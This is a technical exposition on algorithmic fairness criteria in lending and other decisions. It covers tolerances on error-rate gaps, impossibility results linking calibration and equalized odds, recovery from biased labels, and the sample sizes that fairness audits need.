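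If any rule can beat the best constant answer, some rule can do so within any positive tolerance ε, under either criterion. Suppose the most accurate rule beats the constant answer by g and has a gap of d, where d is larger than ε. The lender can apply that rule to a random share ε/d of its applicants and give everyone else the constant answer. The gap is then at most ε, and the accuracy is gε/d above the constant answer's. The impossibility that Pinzón and colleagues prove therefore depends on requiring exact equality. They also mention Sushant Agarwal's 2020 proof that a tolerance doesn't help if the learning algorithm must also satisfy differential privacy, because guaranteeing even a bounded gap then rules out better-than-trivial accuracy.

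In the example with groups A and B, a tolerance reduced the harm to the better-off group. Here, the lender uses the tolerance to refuse people in group 1, nearly half of whom would have repaid, while everyone in group 2 keeps their loan. The same ε can therefore reduce levelling down in one population and reintroduce the original disparity in another.

### How to choose the tolerance

The trade-offs of each tolerance can be calculated, but the calculation doesn't determine which tolerance to choose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) assumes that someone has set the tolerance in advance, and that it depends on the legal, ethical or practical context.

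One possible basis for a tolerance is sampling noise. Suppose an auditor has records of 200 repayers in each group, and the true positive rate is really 80% in both. Chance alone will produce a measured gap of 8 points or more about one time in twenty, so the auditor has too little data to check a tolerance of 2 points.

But noise determines only which gaps an auditor can detect. Tang and colleagues treat which gaps are unacceptable as a separate question. An auditor with millions of records can detect a gap too small to matter, while one with few records may be unable to distinguish a serious gap from chance. If auditors set the tolerance according to the noise, the smallest groups would get the widest tolerances and so the least protection. It seems better to decide first how large a gap is acceptable, and then ask whether there is enough data to detect a larger one.

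The auditor also has to decide what to do in doubtful cases. Tang and colleagues develop formal tests for declaring a violation, where a false accusation is harmful, and screening tests for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse. For a classifier exactly at the tolerance, the formal test raises an alarm 5% of the time in large samples. With the settings in their simulations, the more sensitive of their two screening tests does so about 12.6% of the time. A published tolerance therefore doesn't fully determine how strict an audit is. Tang and colleagues add that an alert from a screening test should not count as a formal finding.

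A regulator could also decide how much accuracy it would give up to narrow the gap by one point, and choose the tolerance at which λ equals that amount. In the example with evenly spread chances, a regulator willing to accept ten extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants for each point would choose a tolerance of about 5 points. This makes the judgement explicit, but it relies on accuracy being the right measure of the harm errors do. If refusing a creditworthy applicant is worse than approving a defaulter, the lender should give that error more weight, since a wider tolerance would not correct for the difference.

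Legal conventions give limited guidance on choosing a tolerance. The best known is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for employment in 1978. It treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It uses a ratio and compares selection rates rather than error rates. In the first lending example, the decision rule that exactly satisfied equalized odds approved 48% of group 1 and 31.5% of group 2, a ratio of 0.66. So a lender can have equal error rates across groups and still fall below the four-fifths threshold. *Group Fairness Metrics* warns more generally that satisfying a fairness metric does not directly imply legal compliance.

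### What a tolerance can hide

The main objection to a tolerance is that it can let a model pass despite a real disparity. If a lender has 100,000 creditworthy applicants in the worse-off group, a five-point gap means the lender refuses 5,000 more of them than it would at the other group's rate.

If the most accurate rule has an equal opportunity gap larger than ε, the most accurate rule within the tolerance has a gap of exactly ε and disadvantages the same group. A tolerance is therefore different from a margin for random error. If many lenders optimise this way on similar data, their gaps won't cancel out.

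Small gaps can also add up over a series of decisions. Suppose an employer screens candidates in four stages, and each stage passes 80% of the good candidates from one group and 75% of those from another. Every stage meets a 5-point tolerance, so an auditor who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong. But if the stages make their errors independently, 41% of good candidates in the first group get through all four, compared with 32% in the second.

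These problems are a reason to apply the tolerance to the final outcome and to publish each group's rates alongside the pass or fail result. They are a weaker reason to require exact equality, because a report of a zero gap can hide levelling down, as it would in the example with groups A and B.

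## Requiring calibration or equal precision as well

A lender can satisfy equalized odds exactly even when groups have different base rates, as in several of the examples above. Different base rates prevent it from doing so with informative predictions only when it must also meet a second criterion, such as predictive parity or calibration. Summaries of the impossibility theorems often leave out this condition.

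### Equal error rates force unequal precision

Precision is the share of positive decisions that are correct, which in lending is the share of approved applicants who would repay. Approved repayers make up π_a TPR_a of group a, and approved defaulters make up (1 − π_a)FPR_a, so

precision_a = π_a TPR_a / [π_a TPR_a + (1 − π_a)FPR_a].

The number of approved repayers for each approved defaulter is therefore

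precision_a/(1 − precision_a) = [π_a/(1 − π_a)] × (TPR_a/FPR_a).

Equalized odds makes the last factor the same in both groups, but the first factor depends only on the base rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the rule has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 | 240 |
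| Defaulters approved | 100 | 140 |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 20% | 10% |

Group 1 has 4 approved repayers for each approved defaulter, and group 2 has about 1.7. The ratio between these numbers is 7/3 for every equalized-odds rule that approves some repayers and some defaulters in these groups. A better rule can shrink the gap in precision by bringing both precisions closer to 100%. If it approved 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in each group, the precisions would be 95% and 89%.

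Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the same relation as

FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR,

and uses it to explain why COMPAS could satisfy predictive parity and still have unequal error rates. If precision is equal and base rates differ, the two groups can't have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

This statement leaves out an exception. If the lender approves no defaulters, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the lender can then equalise the true positive rates at any level. The classifier needn't be perfect, since it may refuse many repayers, but the lender must be certain that everyone it approves will repay. If the share of refused applicants who would have repaid must also be equal, only a perfect classifier complies.

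### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration within each group and equal average scores across groups, both among repayers and among defaulters. They want calibration because, without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

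The proof is short. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − π_a)x + π_a y = π_a, or x/(1 − y) = π_a/(1 − π_a).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates differ. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0, y = 1 and the fraction is undefined.

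All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. If base rates are equal, the lender can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score. That score carries no information, and a more informative one that meets the conditions may not exist. If everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

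Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, but it is weak at the tolerances people use. If each condition holds to within a relative error of 5%, their bound implies only that either the base rates are within about 32 percentage points of each other or repayers' average score is at least 0.68. For base rates of 50% and 30%, the bound imposes no constraint unless the error is below about 2.6%.

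Matsui Smola and Smola replace calibration with a weaker condition, that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, whatever that chance is. Even so, when base rates differ, only perfect prediction can satisfy both this condition and equal error rates at every threshold.

### Equal opportunity with predictive parity

Equal opportunity doesn't constrain the false positive rates, so it can hold alongside predictive parity. Chouldechova's formula then determines the ratio between the false positive rates. If the base rate is 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, group 1's false positive rate must be 7/3 times group 2's. If precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in both groups, the false positive rates are 20% and 8.6%.

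The lender must also be able to achieve those rates. An informative rule in group 1 has a precision above 50%, because approving people at random would give 50%. Group 2 can match this only if some of its members have more than a 50% chance of repaying. This condition is also sufficient, because the lender can approve a small share of those people and choose a less selective rule in group 1.

The earlier example with groups A and B has these base rates, and the lender there has kept only yes-or-no decisions.

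| Rule | A: FPR, TPR | B: FPR, TPR | Precision, A and B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10%, 80% | 20%, 60% | 89%, 56% | 20.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 7.5%, 60% | 20%, 60% | 89%, 56% | 24.9% |
| Equalized odds | 20%, 60% | 20%, 60% | 75%, 56% | 28.0% |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 46.7%, 60% | 20%, 60% | 56%, 56% | 34.7% |

Adding predictive parity to equal opportunity costs more here than moving to equalized odds. The lender can't raise precision in group B, so it lowers precision in group A by randomly approving 45% of the applicants it had refused in that group and keeping only 64% of the original approvals. This is levelling down again, and it benefits only defaulters in group A. A lender that still had its scores might instead raise precision in group B by approving fewer applicants from that group.

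### Equal approval rates

Predictive parity can also hold alongside equal approval rates, but equal opportunity then fails if the groups' base rates differ. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that the true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. If the lender approves 300 of the 1,000 applicants in each group and 80% of those approved repay, it approves 240 repayers in each group. That is 48% of the repayers in group 1 and 80% of those in group 2.

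The conflict with equalized odds is sharper because, as noted earlier, only an uninformative rule satisfies both criteria when base rates differ.

### Calibration with one error constraint

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, ask what remains possible if the lender keeps calibration and gives up one of the two error constraints. They calculate error rates from average scores, without applying a threshold. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of defaulters, and the generalised false negative rate is one minus the average score of repayers. They allow any constraint that equalises a weighted sum of these two rates.

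Suppose repayers' scores average 0.7 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, and the lender can't improve either score. With base rates of 50% and 30%, calibration fixes the defaulters' averages at 0.30 and about 0.17.

To equalise the repayers' average scores, the lender picks half of group 1 at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 0.5. Repayers in group 1 now average 0.6, and the scores are still calibrated. But defaulters in group 1 now average 0.4, so the gap between the two groups' defaulters grows from 13 points to 23.

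To equalise the defaulters' averages instead, the lender has to raise group 2's from 0.17 to 0.30, which it can do only by giving everyone in group 2 a score of 0.30. If group 1's scores were any less informative, no calibrated score would work. In general, the weighted error in the group with the higher error must not exceed the error the other group would have if everyone in it were given its own base rate as a score.

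Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method meets the constraint with lower error than this random withholding of information. They don't find the result attractive, because it worsens predictions for randomly chosen members of one group. They also prove that only perfect prediction can satisfy calibration and two different constraints of this kind.

In their experiments on census income data, equalising the false negative rates of men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart disease data, they counted a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive. The weighted errors of the two age groups were already close, so little had to change. On COMPAS data, they found no calibrated way to equalise the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. They suggest that it may often be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates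 than to try for both.

### Calibrated scores and equal-error decisions

That advice depends on applying both requirements to the score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. A lender for whom a false positive costs k times as much as a false negative approves everyone with a calibrated score of at least c = k/(k + 1), whatever their group. The score's designer can therefore influence the lender's error rates without asking it to use different thresholds for different groups.

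A decision rule can come from applying a cutoff c to a calibrated score if and only if, in each group, the share of applicants who would repay is at least c among those approved (the group's precision) and below c among those refused. The condition is necessary because, in each group, approved applicants' scores average at least c, refused applicants' scores average less than c, and calibration makes each average equal the share who would repay. It is sufficient because the designer can give each applicant a score equal to the share who would repay among applicants in the same group who received the same decision.

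In the table at the start of this section, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.20 in group 1 and about 0.63 and 0.10 in group 2. These scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.4 produces the same error rates in both groups. Precision and average scores still differ between the groups, so this doesn't contradict Chouldechova or Kleinberg and colleagues.

For equalized odds, the shared error rates must satisfy

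TPR/FPR ≥ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − π_L)/π_L]

(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) > [(1 − c)/c] × [π_H/(1 − π_H)],

where π_L is the lower base rate and π_H the higher. With base rates of 30% and 50% and a cutoff of 0.4, such a point exists exactly when both groups' ROC curves pass above a false positive rate of 37.5% and a true positive rate of 58.3%. That is a modest standard, and better data make it easier to meet. If the cutoff is above both base rates or below both, the criteria are always compatible, but perhaps only because the lender can refuse or approve everyone.

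Reich and Vijaykumar then search for the most accurate calibrated score that gives equal error rates. On COMPAS data, with a cutoff of 0.54, they eliminated the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found that calibrated scores could not meet even one error-rate constraint on COMPAS data, but their constraint applied to average scores.

In a second test, Reich and Vijaykumar used US survey data to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, and required equal opportunity between people with more and less education. Without this constraint, the true positive rates were 79.5% and 66.1%. Equalising them at 72.7% raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532, and requiring calibration as well did not raise it further. Leaving sensitive features out of the model, a common alternative, gave a loss of 0.591 and lower true positive rates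 for both groups.

The method equalises error rates by giving the lender less information than the designer has, so a lender with access to the original files would have a reason to decide differently. The lender's loss doesn't reflect this drawback. The result also depends on the cutoff. A lender that applied a cutoff of 0.65 to the scores above would refuse everyone in group 2 but still approve 80% of the repayers in group 1. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that works for a range of cutoffs, but it is possible for fewer populations and its scores are less accurate.

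### Equal precision first

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require equal precision and an equal share of repayers among refused applicants, then look for the rule that departs least from equalized odds. Calibrated scores don't guarantee either equality. If one group has more people far above the threshold, its approved applicants repay more often, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

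The size of the departure required depends on the base rates and on how accurately the lender predicts repayment. Suppose 80% of approved applicants and 20% of refused applicants would repay in both groups. If the base rates are 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, the lender must approve half of group 1 and a sixth of group 2. The true positive rates are then 80% and 44%, and the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. If better prediction changed the repayment shares to 90% and 10%, the true positive rates would be 90% and 75%, and the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%.

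Benger and Ligett's algorithm finds the best such rule exactly, using coin flips where necessary. On FICO credit scores, the most accurate unconstrained rule had a precision of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for Black borrowers. Equalising both shares reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. On Californian income data, with men and women as the groups, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. Benger and Ligett report that the rule closest to equalized odds is often nearly as accurate as the best rule with equal precision, but it may still be far from equalized odds, as the 36-point gap in the example shows.

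### How much a small margin helps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They let precision and both error rates differ between groups by up to a chosen margin. They count the combinations of these values, in whole percentages, that satisfy Chouldechova's formula in each group, leaving out perfect precision and a few other extreme cases. For base rates of 30% and 50%, they find no combinations at a margin of zero, 257 at 5 points and 2,269 at 10. For base rates of 40% and 50%, they find 1,116 at 5 points. They conclude that many models can meet a 5-point margin when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20.

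These counts are a poor guide to how many useful models exist. Of the 257 combinations, 115 have a precision below 50% in both groups, so in the group with the 50% base rate they are worse than approving people at random. For the rest, a 5-point margin helps mainly when prediction is already good. With base rates of 50% and 30%, Chouldechova's formula gives these limits:

| Precision in group 2 | Highest possible TPR in group 2 |
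|---|---|
| 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 80% | 85% |

The choice of criteria also affects which error rates are possible. If overall accuracy replaces precision, Bell and colleagues' formula shows that a 5-point margin allows three quarters of all pairs of error rates when base rates differ by 20 points, and every pair when they differ by 10.

Bell and colleagues also tested 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute from five real datasets. For each combination, they used an optimisation program to search for a set of people to select that would keep all three gaps within a small margin, with precision capped at 70% in the main results. They found a suitable set for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations, including a task with base rates from 49% to 69% across racial groups. One of the failures had base rates of 27% and 9%.

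The program had everyone's true outcome, however, and could choose which mistakes to make and in which group. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set exists, so does a model that selects it, because a function could map each person's position in the dataset to the required decision. This assumes a classifier that can produce any labelling. A real classifier has to treat people with the same features alike, apart from any randomization, so its errors fall where the features are uninformative. The experiment therefore shows that the base rates allow a compliant rule, but not that a lender could find one with the data it has. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such models. Jiang and Dobriban's method for imposing several criteria at once is a more demanding test, because it is limited to rules that a given score can produce.

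In the example with groups A and B, a 5-point margin on precision and both error rates means the lender can approve at most 27% of group B's repayers. Its total error is then at least 37%, compared with 40% if it refuses everyone and 20.5% under the unconstrained rule. Now suppose the base rates and margin stay the same, but better data gives group B a false positive rate of 8% and a true positive rate of 80%. The lender could then comply by raising group A's false positive rate from 10% to 13% and lowering its true positive rate from 80% to 75%, which would increase the total error only from 13.3% to 15.3%.

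## When the recorded outcomes are biased against one group

The calculations so far assume that the lender's records accurately show who repays. Many datasets instead record a proxy for the outcome, such as a new arrest rather than a new offence. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of treating patients as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

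Base rates and error rates calculated from biased outcome records reflect the errors in those records. A classifier can therefore appear to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds when it violates them, or the reverse.

### Missing and mislabelled repayers

Blum and Stangl study two kinds of bias against a disadvantaged group, B, and assume that the records for group A are accurate. With under-representation, each positive case in group B has a fixed chance of being missing from the data. With labelling bias, each positive case in group B stays in the data but has a fixed chance, ν, of being labelled negative. Labelling bias could arise when a résumé-screening system learns from a biased hiring manager's past scores.

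The model here is the earlier one, with the same approved share p and unavoidable error η in both groups. The table shows the results of applying the optimal rule to 1,000 applicants in group B, with p = 50% and η = 10%.

| | Accurate records | Half the repayers missing | Half the repayers recorded as defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded repayers, approved and refused | 450, 50 | 225, 25 | 225, 25 |
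| Recorded defaulters, approved and refused | 50, 450 | 50, 450 | 275, 475 |
| Recorded base rate | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Recorded true positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Recorded approval rate | 50% | 37% | 50% |

The true positive rate stays at 90% because the bias is random among repayers. It removes half of the approved ones and half of the refused ones, which leaves nine approved for each one refused. The false positive rate rises under relabelling because 225 approved repayers now count as approved defaulters. In general, relabelling gives a recorded false positive rate of

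[(1 − π)FPR + νπTPR] / [(1 − π) + νπ],

which is a weighted average of the true false positive rate and the true positive rate.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a more general condition. Among people in the same group with the same true outcome, recording errors must be unrelated to the classifier's decisions. If the only errors are also positive outcomes recorded as negative, the true positive rate calculated from the recorded outcomes is correct, however common the errors are.

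An auditor who trusted the relabelled records would report a gap of 27 percentage points in the false positive rate, although the rule satisfies equalized odds exactly. A lender that trained a classifier on these records would do more damage. Only 45% of the group B applicants it should approve appear as repayers, so the most accurate classifier on the records refuses everyone in group B. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds a similar effect in experiments, where relabelling positives in the training data lowers the disadvantaged group's true positive rate. This relabelling harms fairness considerably more than under-representing the group does.

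### How equal opportunity can recover the optimal rule

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the lender trains on the relabelled records. The table shows how the lender's most accurate classifier under each constraint performs on the true outcomes.

| Constraint imposed on the records | True TPR, A and B | True FPR, A and B | True total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 0% | 10%, 0% | 30% |
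| Equal opportunity | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 10% |
| Equalized odds | 90%, 90% | 37%, 10% | 16.7% |

Equal opportunity recovers the optimal rule. It would require a lender that refused everyone in group B to also refuse everyone in group A, where the records show that most approved applicants repay.

Blum and Stangl prove when this works, for a combination of both biases. Let r be group B's share of the population, and let β_P and β_N be the shares of its true positives and true negatives that remain in the data. The most accurate equal-opportunity classifier on the biased data is the optimal rule for the true population if

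(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_P(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_N] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_N − ηβ_P(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that, counting both groups together, recorded repayers outnumber recorded defaulters among the applicants whom the optimal rule approves, so the rule looks more accurate than refusing everyone. The second means that recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers among the applicants it refuses, so the rule also looks more accurate than approving everyone. These two comparisons are enough because p and η are the same in both groups, so under equal true positive rates the lender must match any useful change in one group with the same change in the other. The recorded error then changes linearly between the optimal rule and a constant one, so it is lowest at one of those two rules.

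In the example, equal opportunity recovers the optimal rule as long as ν is below 89%, whereas an unconstrained lender refuses everyone in group B once ν passes 44%. Recovery is easier when group B is small, because the accurate data about group A then outweigh the biased data about group B. If group B is at most a quarter of the population, equal opportunity recovers the optimal rule for any η below one third, however severe the bias, as long as some positives are still recorded.

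### Why other corrections work less widely

Equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity when repayers are missing from the records but not relabelled, since neither error rate changes. It fails under relabelling because the optimal rule no longer appears to comply. In the example, the lender has to raise group A's false positive rate to 37%, group B's recorded rate. To do so, it approves 30% of the group A applicants it should refuse, and it also refuses about 3% of those it should approve. The recorded error rates are then equal, but the constraint has created a true gap of 27 points.

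Equal approval rates don't recover the optimal rule when repayers are missing from the records. The optimal rule approves only 37% of the group B applicants who remain, so a lender that matches group A's 50% has to approve people it should refuse. When relabelling is the only bias, equal approval rates seem adequate, contrary to Blum and Stangl, because relabelling doesn't change whom the optimal rule approves, and it still approves half of each group. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions for recovery with equal approval rates, and when no cases are missing these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. Their conditions also allow recovery when repayers are missing, but only because Sharma and Deshpande calculate approval rates over all applicants, including the missing ones.

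A lender could instead give group B's recorded repayers more weight until their share matches group A's. In the example, each would count three times, and an unconstrained classifier would then recover the optimal rule. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting works against either bias alone but can fail when both are present. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay and the features predict repayment perfectly. If two thirds of group B's defaulters are missing from the data and half of its repayers are recorded as defaulters, the recorded base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Refusing everyone in group B then looks as accurate as the optimal rule.

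### Relaxing the assumptions

Sharma and Deshpande start from what the bias does to each applicant's apparent chance of repaying. In group B, a true chance s becomes

s′ = (1 − ν)s / [s + c(1 − s)], where c = β_N/β_P.

When half the repayers in one group are recorded as defaulters, a 90% chance of repaying appears as 45% and a 10% chance appears as 5%. The applicants' order stays the same, so some threshold on the biased score still separates them correctly. Imposing equal opportunity can identify that threshold without an estimate of the bias.

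They also prove that, for any population, exactly the same classifiers satisfy equal opportunity before and after the bias. An audit of true positive rates therefore remains valid even if p and η differ between groups. The bias can change only which of these classifiers looks most accurate.

Sharma and Deshpande show that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's model. They then let the probability of error vary between people up to a maximum δ, which replaces η in the inequalities. In stating this result, they assume that the optimal rule satisfies equal opportunity if it approves the same share of each group and the base rates are equal. The earlier example with unavoidable errors of 10% and 30% shows that these conditions are not enough, so the result needs equal opportunity as a separate assumption.

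Two further results drop the restrictions on how the chances of repaying are distributed:

- A classifier may decline to decide about applicants whose chances lie between δ and 1 − δ. If its other decisions satisfy equal opportunity on the true data, training on the biased data recovers those decisions under the same inequalities.
- A lender may be limited to a particular family of models. Recovery then requires the best model in the family to stay the best when the chances shift slightly, by an amount that a number ε measures. If no cases are missing, the condition is rν ≤ ε. With ε = 0.05 and group B a fifth of the population, the lender can tolerate relabelling of up to 25% of group B's repayers.

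Bias can also accumulate when data pass through several biased stages, which Sharma and Deshpande model. In the example, if each stage relabels a fifth of those still recorded as repayers, equal opportunity recovers the optimal rule after nine stages but not after ten.

### When the groups really differ

All these theorems require the optimal rule to satisfy equal opportunity on the true outcomes. If it doesn't, because true base rates or unavoidable errors differ between the groups, the constraint excludes it even when the records are perfect.

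Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated this for equalized odds. They set η at 40% and deleted 40% of the minority's positive cases. When the optimal rule approved half of each group, training with the constraint recovered it almost perfectly. When it approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained classifier agreed with it on only 42% of minority cases, which is worse than random guessing. The true base rates in that simulation were close, at 56% and 50%, but the optimal rule's true positive rates were 86% and 60%. Recovery also failed when η differed between the groups.

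Even with equal groups, recovery needed a lot of data. The constrained model agreed with the optimal rule on an average of 84% of cases when trained on 300 examples and 98% when trained on 30,000. With 3,000 examples and at most 20% of the minority's positives missing, an unconstrained model did better.

Equal opportunity can still reduce true error even when it doesn't recover the optimal rule. In the earlier example, the optimal rule approves 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, and η is 10% in both. If half of group 2's repayers are recorded as defaulters, an unconstrained lender refuses everyone in group 2, and its true error is 22%. Under equal opportunity, the true error is 12.4%, the same as with accurate records. The optimal rule's error is 10%.

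Liao and Naghizadeh find that this protection extends beyond the simple model, though not always in full. They assume only that higher scores mean a higher chance of repaying. A lender that learns an equal opportunity rule from relabelled data still satisfies equal opportunity on the true population, but it sets higher thresholds for both groups and earns less than it would with accurate records. In their test on FICO credit scores, an unconstrained lender excluded Black applicants entirely at fairly low levels of relabelling, and the equal opportunity constraint prevented this.

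### Errors that are not random

The true positive rate stays the same only if the bias affects approved and refused repayers at the same rate. Suppose an auditor has the relabelled records from the first table and knows that 250 of the recorded defaulters would have repaid, but not which ones. If the optimal rule refused all 250, the true positive rate is 225/500, or 45%. If it approved them all, the rate is 475/500, or 95%. The recorded rate of 90% is therefore compatible with an actual rate anywhere from 45% to 95%.

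Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive bounds of this kind and apply them to COMPAS, where the positive outcome is reoffending but the records cover only rearrests. In those records, white defendants had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%, while Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Fogliato and colleagues consider the case where enough white reoffenders escaped arrest to make the true reoffending rates equal. If the records for Black defendants are accurate, these hidden reoffenders would make up 12% of white defendants. For most ways of distributing them between high and low scores, the true gaps in error rates would be larger than the recorded ones, which undermines the argument that the gaps merely reflect different base rates.

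Past decisions can also hide outcomes selectively. If a lender used to approve group B applicants only when they scored above 0.7, every recorded repayer in that group scores above 0.7. A new threshold of 0.6 then has a recorded true positive rate of 100%, however many people below 0.6 would have repaid. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that a classifier adjusted to equal opportunity on such records can still disadvantage the group that past decision-makers gave less benefit of the doubt.

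Recording some defaulters as repayers distorts the measured true positive rate, even when the errors are random, because the rate is then calculated partly on defaulters. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which group A's labels are accurate and a quarter of group B's are wrong, with errors in both directions. The constrained classifier has a recorded true positive rate of 50% in each group, but the true rates are 50% in group A and 67% in group B. It also makes more mistakes in both groups than the optimal rule, which satisfies equal opportunity on the true data.

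### Telling bias from a real difference

Accurate records would match the relabelled records in the first table if half of group B had a 45% chance of repaying and the other half had a 5% chance. With groups of equal size, equal opportunity produces the same classifier in both cases. The constraint reduces the true error from 30% to 10% if the records are biased, but raises it from 17.5% to 20% if they are accurate. The lender can't tell from the records which case it is in, but in this example it risks much less by imposing the constraint than by omitting it.

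Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a recorded gap in base rates reflects bias. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor in arrests. There is therefore a much stronger case for attributing the recorded gap to bias in drug arrests than in arrests for violent crime.

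## Learning and checking the criteria from limited data

Biased records mislead a lender no matter how many it has. Sampling error shrinks as the data grow, but it never disappears and is largest for small groups with rare outcomes. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that samples give very accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. When they aren't, which is often, the amount of data limits both what a lender can achieve and what an auditor can check.

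### Why nobody can confirm exact equality

In the earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues, with two repayers from one group and three from the other, the true positive rates in the sample can match only at 0 or 1. More data doesn't necessarily help. With 200 repayers in one group and 201 in the other, the rates can again match only at 0 or 1, because 200 and 201 have no common factor other than 1. Approving 160 of the 200 and 161 of the 201 gives rates of 80.0% and 80.1%, which fails the exact criterion.

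Coin flips remove this obstacle, since a lender can choose their probabilities so that the expected rates in the sample are equal. A statistical obstacle remains, because an auditor can't distinguish a gap of zero from one too small to detect. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 2,500 times as many people as detecting a gap of five points, and even with that many people an auditor could miss a smaller gap.

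### How many people an audit needs

Woodworth and colleagues propose a simple test for equalized odds with tolerance ε. The auditor measures the gaps in the true and false positive rates in a sample, takes the larger, and raises an alarm if it exceeds ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test clears a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly and catches one whose true gap is ε or more, provided the sample size n satisfies

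n > 16 log(32/δ)/(ε²P_min).

The logarithm is natural, and P_min is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. The 16 comes from requiring each measured rate to be within ε/4 of the true one. The measured gap between two rates is then off by at most ε/2, which is just enough to distinguish a true gap of zero from a true gap of ε.

For a tolerance of 5 points, a P_min of 5% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 830,000 people. The next table also uses a δ of 5% and covers cases where the rarest combination is in the smaller group, or in either group if they are equal in size.

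| Smaller group's share | Its base rate | P_min | Sufficient sample, 5-point tolerance | Sufficient sample, 10-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 165,000 | 41,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 830,000 | 210,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 4.1 million | 1.0 million |
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 41 million | 10 million |

Base rates limit how quickly anyone can learn a lender's error rates, though not which error rates the lender can reach. Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample needed, while reducing δ from 5% to 1% adds only about a quarter.

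These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. The formula is very conservative because it has to hold for any error rates and covers all four combinations of group and outcome at once. Suppose an auditor cares only about the true positive rate, the rate is near 80%, and the other group is much larger. A normal approximation then suggests that about 1,000 repayers from the small group are enough for a 5-point tolerance. If such repayers make up 5% of the population, the auditor needs a sample of about 20,000 people, roughly a fortieth of what the formula requires. The required sample size still grows in inverse proportion to P_min.

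The test also gives no guarantee for gaps between exact compliance and a clear violation. A lender with a true gap of 4 points is within a 5-point tolerance but will usually trigger the alarm, which goes off at 2.5 points.

An auditor can save a lot of effort by choosing whom to sample. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the data requirement by the smallest number of people sampled from any group, although its bound is for equal approval rates. For equal opportunity, the corresponding number is the smallest number of repayers sampled from any group. An auditor who can draw 2,000 repayers per group from existing records gets about the same precision as from a random sample of 20,000 people. Repayers can be selected this way only when the outcomes are already known.

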